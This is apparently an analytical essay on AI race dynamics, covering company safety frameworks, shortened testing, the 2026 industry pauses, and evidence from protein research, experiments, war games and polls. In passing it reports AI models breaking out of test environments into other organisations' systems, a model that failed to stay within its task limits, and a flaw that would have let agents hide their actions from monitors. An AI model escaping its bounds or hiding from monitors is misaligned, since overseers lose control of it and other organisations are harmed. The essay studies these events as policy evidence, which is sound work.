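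Technology executives were citing competition with China before ChatGPT was released. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Zuckerberg told the Senate that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors.

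The argument has also helped companies oppose safety rules. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests before powerful models were released. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often appealed to competition between countries and that some senators then took up their case for light regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a May 2025 hearing at which leading senators from both parties said they wanted to beat China and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

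Self-interest is easiest to see when companies cite the same race to argue for opposite policies. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world and calls export controls misguided. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, says America wins by keeping chips from them. Each recommends a policy that would help its own business, though that doesn't prove either is insincere. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his case for racing. The fund would profit if he persuaded people, but he would also have had good reason to start it if he believed his own forecast. The AI Now Institute calls the arms race story a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it wins them their government's support.

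A company's opposition to binding rules is also a clue to which game it is playing. A company in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, so it should welcome a law that slows it and its competitors equally, as Amodei did when he proposed a speed limit on self-improvement. A company that opposes every such law must think the laws are badly designed, fear that foreign competitors will gain, or prefer the race to any shared restraint. Game theorists call the last case deadlock. Trust and inspections cannot solve it, because the company does not want the restraint they would make possible.

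### What restrains a company but not a state

Companies face restraints that states mostly escape. Courts can make a company pay for at least part of the harm it does, and customers can stop buying from it. Its researchers can resign far more easily than a population can change countries. The early OpenAI emails suggest that a good cause helps a company keep its researchers. Altman reported that his new colleagues were unworried by DeepMind's offers because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side, though he also raised their pay.

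Researchers who resign over safety deprive the company of skilled people and may embarrass it into taking more care. But if they then found a competitor, as the researchers who left to start Anthropic did, they also add another company to the race.

The most important difference is that companies are subject to a government. If Congress required every American developer to complete the same six months of tests, no developer would fall behind another by complying, and none would have to trust the others' promises. Rendall and colleagues write that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a state but that this is much harder between states. No authority could impose the same tests on the United States and China against their will.

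A race between companies is thus easier to stop in principle, but only if the government acts. The jury in Musk's case found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and it did not rule on how OpenAI ought to develop AI. The judge had made clear early in the trial that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers. The federal government has refused to impose a slowdown, citing China as one of its reasons.

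### The rival across town and the rival across the Pacific

In the OpenAI emails from 2015 and 2016, the founders worried about competition from Google and Facebook. In July 2017, Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Greg Brockman, another co-founder, agreed that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018, and perhaps a government project later. But the two had already discussed giving up the non-profit structure eight days earlier, at a meeting about chips. The cost of keeping up with Google had already given them a case for the change, and China's plan strengthened it. The lawsuit and OpenAI's blog made only some of the founders' messages public, so others may show that China mattered more.

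*The three main doctrines* quotes Axios reporters who wrote that their private conversations with President Biden's senior staff always came back to China, and that the staff calculated "every move, every risk" to keep China from reaching advanced AI first.

Which rival puts more pressure on a company depends on how long a delay the company is considering. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, so a company that spends one extra month on tests will almost certainly still be ahead of China, but it may well lose customers to another American company. Suppose that a six-month delay gives an American competitor an 80% chance of getting ahead and a Chinese one a 10% chance. Suppose also that losing to the American company is less bad, with W at 0.3 instead of 1. If C is 9 and each competitor has a 20% chance of losing control, competition from the American one alone would justify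 accepting a risk of about 18%, and competition from the Chinese one alone about 3%.

Suppose that a law stops all American companies for two years. The American competitor no longer counts, but the Chinese one might have an 80% chance of getting ahead, which brings the accepted risk back to 22%. Fear of China is therefore a serious reason to hesitate over a long national pause, but a poor reason for one company to skip a month of tests, because the only rivals likely to overtake it in that month are companies that American law could require to run the same tests.

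## What companies did with their safety rules and tests

No American law requires frontier developers to run the same tests before a launch, so each company writes its own safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written conditional commitments, which are safety promises that a company may loosen if its competitors don't keep to the same standard.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tests its models for three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research, including work on the AI itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these needs adequate safeguards, usually before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified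 those safeguards.

Under the framework, which OpenAI last updated on 15 April 2025, the company "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and share evidence that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

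OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards do less good when a rival is careless. Suppose OpenAI's model refuses 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and an equally capable rival model refuses only 60%. A terrorist will use the rival's model, so OpenAI adds little danger by lowering its refusal rate to 90%, and biologists with legitimate questions get more answers.

The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because an AI can escape without anyone choosing to use it. If a rival's model has a 5% chance of escaping and OpenAI's has a separate 5% chance, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 10%. Weaker safeguards at OpenAI would raise that figure no matter how careless the rival is. The condition about overall risk should therefore stop OpenAI from using the clause in such a case, even though the clause covers self-improving AI as well as the other two abilities.

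That condition also separates the formula's two reasons for accepting risk. Under the clause, OpenAI may consider the rival's recklessness but not its own fear of defeat. But OpenAI's leaders make that judgement themselves, and they have a stake in the answer.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't use the clause. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and each time it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major launches, but it may summarise that reasoning, and a summary could easily leave out how much rivals' models affected the decision.

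Google DeepMind and Meta made similar allowances for competitors in the safety frameworks they published in February 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's precautions might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta reserved its highest danger level for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. Under that definition, a model's danger level can fall because a competitor has released an equally capable model.

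### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic went further than adding an exception and dropped its pledge to pause training. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, omits that pledge.

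Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic loosened its promise because it expected careless rivals, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only once a rival has released a dangerous model.

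The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". One of the policy's danger levels is AI that can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most powerful states could not misuse or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises security research, records of all critical development work, and reports reviewed by at least one outside expert.

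An appendix lists two situations in which Anthropic will still delay a model at that level:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case. It will then wait until it is at least as careful as they are.

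This is close to the behavior of a player in a stag hunt, who holds back if the others do. But a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the second promise. If it had five competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of being careful, all five would be careful only about a third of the time. The second promise also applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that they are careful, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. When the evidence is unclear, neither promise requires it to wait.

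The table compares the two companies' rules.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What lets the company do less | A rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | A rival is close and has not shown that it is careful |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leaders, with oversight by a board committee | Chief executive and a safety officer; also the board and a separate trust if the argument relies heavily on rivals |
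| What it must publish | That it has changed its requirements, and evidence that it is still more careful than the rival | A comparison with rivals, the benefits of going ahead and its efforts to win regulation |
| What it still promises | To halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards | To delay if it is clearly ahead or if all close rivals are careful |

Anthropic has kept revising the policy. In April Anthropic (2026) added a reminder that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

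### Other reasons for the change

Anthropic gives competition as its reason for the change, but other reasons are also plausible. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new version, thinks specific commitments were a mistake from the start, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic also writes that it has found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid. Someone could hold both views without fearing any rival. Earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to loosen key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones, so version 3.0 broadened an existing exception.

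The timing also fits more than one explanation. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the level of AI research skill at which the old rules required a written case on the dangers of misalignment. It added that confidently ruling out that level was "becoming increasingly difficult". Pressure from close rivals would give a company good reason to drop a pledge just before it became a burden. But a company would also want to rewrite rules that depended on its tests if those tests no longer gave clear results.

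Anthropic no longer trusted those judgements, so it had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model. It published the first of these reports the same day. Anthropic dropped a promise about its future actions but took on more duties to explain its decisions. Those duties make the decisions easier to criticise, but they don't prevent Anthropic from taking a risk it has explained. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers Williams and Freund call the revision the policy's most significant so far.

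### Shorter tests at OpenAI

On 11 April 2025, four days before OpenAI published its clause about rivals, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had sharply cut the time it spent on safety tests. The time given to testers fell from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and sometimes less than a week for recent models. One current tester called the change "reckless".

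*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also said that tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. It links the cuts to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. When asked for comment, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the new framework.

More frequent releases could explain shorter tests. OpenAI writes in the framework that it now releases better models more often than ever, and so needs automated tests that can keep up, with slower expert studies to check them. If a company goes from testing one model a year for 26 weeks to testing 12 updates a year for a week each, the time per release falls by 96%, but the total falls by only about half. A small update to a model that testers already know may also need less work than a new generation. Neither reason explains why testers would have had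 fewer resources.

The six-month figure is also a poor baseline because it describes a single model. A fair comparison would list several releases and give, for each, the date testers received a near-final version, the launch date, and the staff and computing power the testers had. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope and results of tests for major launches, but not how long they took. The report is good evidence that some people inside OpenAI thought the company was hurrying in early 2025, but much weaker evidence of a trend across the industry.

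Time alone is a crude measure of testing, as Anthropic's record shows. Until October 2024, its rules required a full round of tests every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late, then lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one led to rushed, lower-quality work. Testers got more time for each round, but a model could advance further between rounds.

Long tests can also miss things. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide their actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it relies on in use, but the groups had not checked the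 fixes. Outsiders learned more from this review than from either company's statements about how long it tests.

### The pauses of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees signed in July 2026, said that competition kept each company from slowing down alone. Over the next three months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta slowed some of their work without waiting for an agreement. By then, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems.

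The table lists what the companies held back. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Pretraining is the earlier, longer stage, in which the model learns from vast amounts of text.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal work on a new model, Astra | From 7 August until the work met stricter security rules |
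| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Indefinitely |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks |
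| Anthropic | Pretraining of new frontier models | Six weeks |
| Meta | Release of a Muse model | Not stated |

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* give the dates for August, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the autumn pause. Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within the limits of its task in internal tests. Anthropic described its paused training environments in a 31 August post. In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta's delay was for safety and security reasons, while suggesting that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down.

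OpenAI also made some lasting changes. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources towards safety. Its new monitoring of models uses about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In late September, the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning. Such a rule could help prevent loss of control during training, which a test just before launch cannot do.

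### Astra and the rule to halt

Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level. On 7 August the company announced that Astra might have reached that level for cyberattacks, and paused internal work on it. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the level, described stronger safeguards and prepared to release the model with them. OpenAI did roughly what its framework required, and it tightened its safeguards although it could have looked for a careless rival to justify loosening them.

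But only 25 days passed between the two announcements, and OpenAI itself wrote the standard and judged that Astra met it. In April 2025 it had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the rewrite was still under way in mid-August. In September OpenAI was still citing the April 2025 framework, and its *Safety* page lists no new one among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. The company's most dangerous model thus arrived before the updated framework that OpenAI had expected to have ready for it.

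### What the pauses cost

Two months after its September pause, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it had paused "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure. Amodei wants at least one more year before models reach critical levels. OpenAI's 11-day pause is about 3% of that year, and Anthropic's six weeks are about 12%. The extra monitoring adds little delay. If a doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months of progress, as estimated earlier, a 20% overhead on everything OpenAI does would set it back by less than a month.

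OpenAI probably gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because the product was finished or nearly finished. But it introduced a smaller model in the same series, GPT-6.1 Sol, and in late October published safety documents for another, GPT-6.1 Terra, so it still had new models to sell.

These delays were long enough for a competitor to release a better model first, but a company that loses its lead for a few weeks can regain it with its next launch. The pauses show that frontier developers will accept setbacks of that size for safety or reputation. They provide little evidence of what a company would do if it expected a delay to end its chance of winning, the situation described by the formula and the race models.

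The companies also slowed down at about the same time. Anthropic announced its pause between OpenAI's pauses in August and September, and Meta's delay became public in the same weeks. A company gives up less by pausing while its rivals are pausing too. But none had promised the others anything, and OpenAI complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep to comparable standards. If so, it paused without the assurance that others will cooperate, which a player in a stag hunt usually needs, perhaps because such a short pause risked little.

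### Restraint or fear of scandal

A pause after an incident is weak evidence that a company takes the danger seriously, because a company that cared only about its reputation would pause too. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be serious about the danger or to care only about its reputation, and expects a serious company to pause after 90% of public incidents and the other kind after 80%. A pause should then raise the outsider's confidence that the company is serious from 50% to only 53%.

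A pause that no public incident provoked would be stronger evidence that the company is serious. Suppose the serious company pauses in 40% of the cases where only its private tests look worrying, and the other kind of company does so in 5%. Such a pause should raise the outsider's confidence from 50% to 89%. The numbers are invented to show why it matters what came before each pause.

Two of the decisions in the table may be of this second kind. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests, but in the same month as an incident that had already led it to pause training. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining for six weeks independently of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch. That is the best candidate for restraint without a scandal, but the only public evidence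 for it is Anthropic's own statement. Companies also postpone pretraining for ordinary reasons, such as a chip shortage or a change in a model's design.

A third possible motive is that the companies wanted their systems to work. A developer can't safely use an AI that breaks out of its test environment, even if the developer doesn't fear human extinction and nobody outside the company hears of the breakout. OpenAI said its August measures were part of a wider tightening as its models grew more capable, and not only a response to the breach. That explanation would fit either a concern for safety or a wish to keep using its own agents.

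Records from inside the companies could separate these motives, especially records of who asked for each pause, whether that was before or after journalists started asking questions, and what conditions had to be met before work could resume. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in August that staff would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their training runs to meet the new requirements (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). It would be good evidence of restraint if OpenAI kept to that while a competitor was launching a new model, and of competition if it lowered the requirements that week. The outside evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit, and the auditors required by the White House accord, could check this without publishing trade secrets.

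### Competition or a changed view of the danger

A weakened safety rule is hard to interpret because companies relax their precautions for different reasons. A company that does so because it fears being beaten by a rival has accepted more risk, while one that has honestly concluded that its models are safer than it thought has not.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the highest risk it will accept. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic wants a strong argument that the risk is contained. Neither standard includes a number, so either company could come to accept twice the risk without rewording its policy. Published numbers would still need an outside check, because a company can lower its risk estimate through wishful thinking as well as through an honest change of mind.

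Changed views can also lead a company to ask for stricter rules. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had signed the July letter, called for developers to agree on shared measures of AI progress and on how much their monitoring must improve before they pass each threshold. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people (News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Altman wrote that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about" (Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*).

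OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. Pachocki concedes that companies' scores are hard to compare and that the measure doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores, but it calculated them with internal software, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI sincerely wants mutual restraint, because a company that only wanted credit and expected nothing to follow would propose the same thing. OpenAI could show that it is sincere by supporting a specific law that would slow its own work.

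Altman and Brockman also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. That statement doesn't cover the case that has driven the race since OpenAI's founding, in which a rival is about to build it anyway.

In its policy, Anthropic has promised to explain in a public report if it decides that AI systems such as its own are creating a high risk across the industry, and continues partly because its rivals would create that risk anyway. It has also promised to acknowledge when its own models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. A report that did both would be clearer evidence, directly from the company, that it had accepted a risk because of its competitors.

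## Evidence from experiments, war games and other competitive fields

Researchers cannot rerun a company's launch without its rivals to test whether competition made it less careful. But in some other fields, people do similar work, some under strong competition and others under weak competition, so researchers can compare the results.

### Scientists racing to solve the same protein

The best-measured case comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Several teams may work on the same protein in secret, and the first to publish gets more credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) asked whether this competition makes the work worse.

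Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, each the first of its protein. The archive records when each team collected its X-ray data and when it submitted the finished structure. It also scores every structure on quality. One score measures how detailed the X-ray data are, and another measures how well the team's model fits data set aside as a check.

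Hill and Stein estimated each protein structure's importance by predicting how often other papers would cite it. The predictions used facts known before a project began, such as the species the protein comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. These predictions stood in for the competition each scientist expected, which Hill and Stein could not observe, because proteins with high predicted citations attract more teams. They compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with structures at the 10th. The chance that two teams were racing to finish the same structure was about 10% for the more important structures and 6% for the less important ones. Teams finished the more important structures about two and a half months sooner than the less important ones, which typically took 22 months. The more important structures also scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on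 quality. If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

Important proteins don't seem to have lower-quality structures simply because they are harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, shrank the effect by only about a tenth. The fall in quality was still about half a standard deviation when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist.

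Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, which receive public money to map as many proteins as possible and care less about being first. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories. The fall in quality was smaller in these groups, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain all of it. The groups also spent more time on important proteins than on less important ones, while other laboratories spent less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two kinds of laboratory to competition, which they estimate lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations and shortens the work by more than four months.

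They consider the 0.4 figure conservative, because the genomics groups may compete a little too. But it could also be too high if larger teams cope better with difficult proteins, since the genomics groups list about eight scientists per structure and the other laboratories fewer than five. Part of the measured effect would then come from team size rather than competition.

Hill and Stein tested the effect of rivalry in a survey experiment. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project and told them, at random, either that a rival was almost certainly working on something very similar or that probably nobody was. Among the 309 who completed the survey, those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months and those without one in 17. Those with a rival also planned 3.4% fewer checks overall and 5% to 10% fewer of the most important ones, such as repeating the main experiment. A larger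 survey of 8,237 researchers found that a rival made people in every field plan to finish sooner, and people in nearly every field plan fewer checks.

Respondents were predicting their own behavior, and only about a tenth of the biologists and a twelfth of the larger group answered. Still, they cut their planned time by a third but hardly cut their planned checks. Competition may make people work harder as well as less carefully, or scientists may be reluctant to admit they would skip checks. Either way, a company that launches sooner because of a rival has not necessarily cut its safety work by the same proportion.

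Later teams closed about three-quarters of the quality gap by solving the same protein structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. People could not repair a loss of control over AI by redoing the work.

The scientists cut corners even though losing a race did not ruin them. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten to a protein structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish, so the winner's advantage was well below 1. But a poor structure also did its author very little harm. In an AI race, both losing and a mistake by the winner could be far worse for the developer. The protein study is therefore better evidence of how people treat risks that fall mostly on others, such as harms that limited liability lets a company's shareholders ignore, than of how they treat the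 risk of a disaster that would kill them too.

### People choosing between speed and safety

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. They analysed the choices of 338 players. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know when they would end. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units.

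The winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a separate test of each person's willingness to take risks would predict that person's choices. The data supported neither prediction.

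The rules of the game may explain why the higher maximum made no difference. The table shows what a player would earn on average in a nine-round race against a rival who always chose Safe.

| Maximum risk | Always Safe | Unsafe once | Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

A single Unsafe choice wins the race and adds little risk, even in the most dangerous group. The spiral in Armstrong and colleagues' model starts with the same kind of cut in safety, one that is small but enough to win. The maximum risk matters much more to players who choose Unsafe in most rounds, so the experiment is a poor test of whether people take more care when the danger is greater.

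After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. When the two players were level, a player who had just played Safe and would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next had about a 65% chance if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the theory that each side's shortcuts provoke the other's. But the search was exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the result does not prove cause, because each move depends on everything both players did before.

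The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices. After both players chose Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate suggests that a larger lead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

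The experiment also can't show whether people take more risks with a rival than without one, the most important comparison here, because every player had a rival. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas a loss of control would hurt both sides. A better experiment would have some people develop the technology alone and others play a version in which a setback wiped out both players' earnings. That version would test Tan's cancellation effect, the claim that a shared catastrophe doesn't deter someone who is sure the rival will race.

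Older experiments on contests vary the competitive conditions, although they don't involve AI. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's summary, people in these experiments often take more risk when they are unlikely to win or when more of the reward goes to the winner. Both results fit the idea that competitors who are behind gamble. The effects also depend on the contest's rules, the players' sex and whether they won or lost earlier rounds.

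Han and various co-authors have also studied AI races since 2020 using evolutionary simulations, in which players tend to copy whoever earns more and the researcher tracks which strategies spread. The simulation built for this experiment has four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that start with Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. When players respond strongly to earnings, always Unsafe spreads if the maximum risk is 10%. Starting Unsafe and then copying does best at 60%, and starting Safe and then copying does best at 90%.

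The version of the simulation that best fits the real players is much noisier. In it, when a player sees another earn 50 units more, they copy that player 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Such simulations show what follows from assumptions about rewards and imitation, but they are not independent evidence that developers behave this way.

### War games about advanced AI

War games put people who know the subject into roles closer to those of real decision-makers. In Intelligence Rising, a game from 2018, players act as governments such as those of the United States and China, or as companies such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. Its three lead facilitators have published lessons from nearly four years of games ending in July 2024. An independent party drew out these lessons through structured questioning. They therefore depend on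 what three people noticed and remembered, which is much weaker evidence than a count of how often players cut safety.

RAND runs a larger series of games set in the days after a crisis involving AGI. Players act as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. By October 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders had played 52 two-hour sessions based on nine scenarios. The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

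*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, one of RAND's game scenarios. Players who thought AGI would give a lasting edge to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures are among the checks that could catch a mistake, so in the formula's terms, players who put W higher were willing to give up more checks. But they brought that belief to the game, and they may have differed from the other players in other ways. RAND could test the link by telling half the groups, chosen at random, that being first brings a large advantage and the rest that it brings a small one.

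Other exercises reveal less about rivalry because they begin after something has gone wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents have launched a global cyberattack. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members in a crisis. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a day of scenarios that Canada's government co-hosted in spring 2025 for people from government, universities and business. These exercises can test whether officials are ready for an accident, but not how much risk they would have accepted beforehand to stay ahead of a rival.

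A game's designers can largely decide whether its players cooperate. One person who played in two sessions of another exercise said they ended in opposite ways. In the first, an unusually worried and competent American government led an international pause, and humans easily kept control. In the second, China was the worried and competent government, the other players behaved as people expect them to in reality, and the AIs won easily. The player thought this was because China has much less leverage than the United States. The sessions suggest that it matters which country wants to stop, but they can't show how likely either country is to want that, because the organisers chose which government would be cautious.

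Players also lose nothing if their imaginary country is destroyed, which could make them bolder than real officials. But they know the exercise is about catastrophe, which could make them more careful than officials who have not thought about the subject. A game compresses years of decisions into hours and leaves out investors, elections and test results that officials only half believe, all of which shape real decisions. Researchers often run only a few sessions. If players cut safety in three runs out of four, the 95% confidence interval for how often such groups would do so is about 19% to 99%. War games are better for finding moves that planners had overlooked, such as bypassing normal procedures to save time, than for estimating how often anyone would make them.

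### Whether voters would take more risk to beat China

Pollsters have asked Americans about China and AI safety in several ways, and the answers depend heavily on the question. Most people want the United States to lead in AI when they are asked only about leadership, with no mention of tradeoffs. Gallup found that 79% think it is important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, based on 2,000 people, reports a similar result.

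Poll questions that ask people to weigh caution against the race get a different response. A Fox News poll asked people to choose between a careful approach to manage AI's risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). A Change Research poll told people that stricter rules might cause the United States to lose its lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). The AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between kinds of regulation after presenting arguments for and against, including the argument that premature rules would cede ground to China (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

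In a third kind of question, pollsters have people compare two risks. America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling group, asked whether Chinese leadership in AI or rapid American development was the greater risk to American safety.

| Poll | What it asked people to weigh | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Importance of having more advanced AI than other countries | 79% say it is important |
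| Balara, December 2025 | Careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Swartz, April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% none |
| AI Policy Institute, same poll | Temporary ban on more powerful systems, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% none |
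| America's New Majority Project | Which is the greater risk, Chinese leadership or rapid American development | More chose Chinese leadership |

These answers are compatible. Someone can want America to lead, fear a Chinese lead more than rapid development by American companies, and still want safety rules, especially if they doubt the rules would harm America much. Gallup found this combination in its poll, where most people preferred to keep safety and security rules even if development slowed. America's New Majority Project concludes that the Chinese threat can weaken support for restrictions, but that supporters of rapid development are still a minority.

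Some of the sponsors have a stake in the answers. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for AI regulation. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a poll paid for by a coalition of artists whose work AI threatens, in which more people supported guardrails than agreed that leading China in technology is important. People responded to the two statements separately, so the poll does not show which one they would give up. However, the Fox News and Gallup results point the same way, and neither organisation campaigns for AI regulation.

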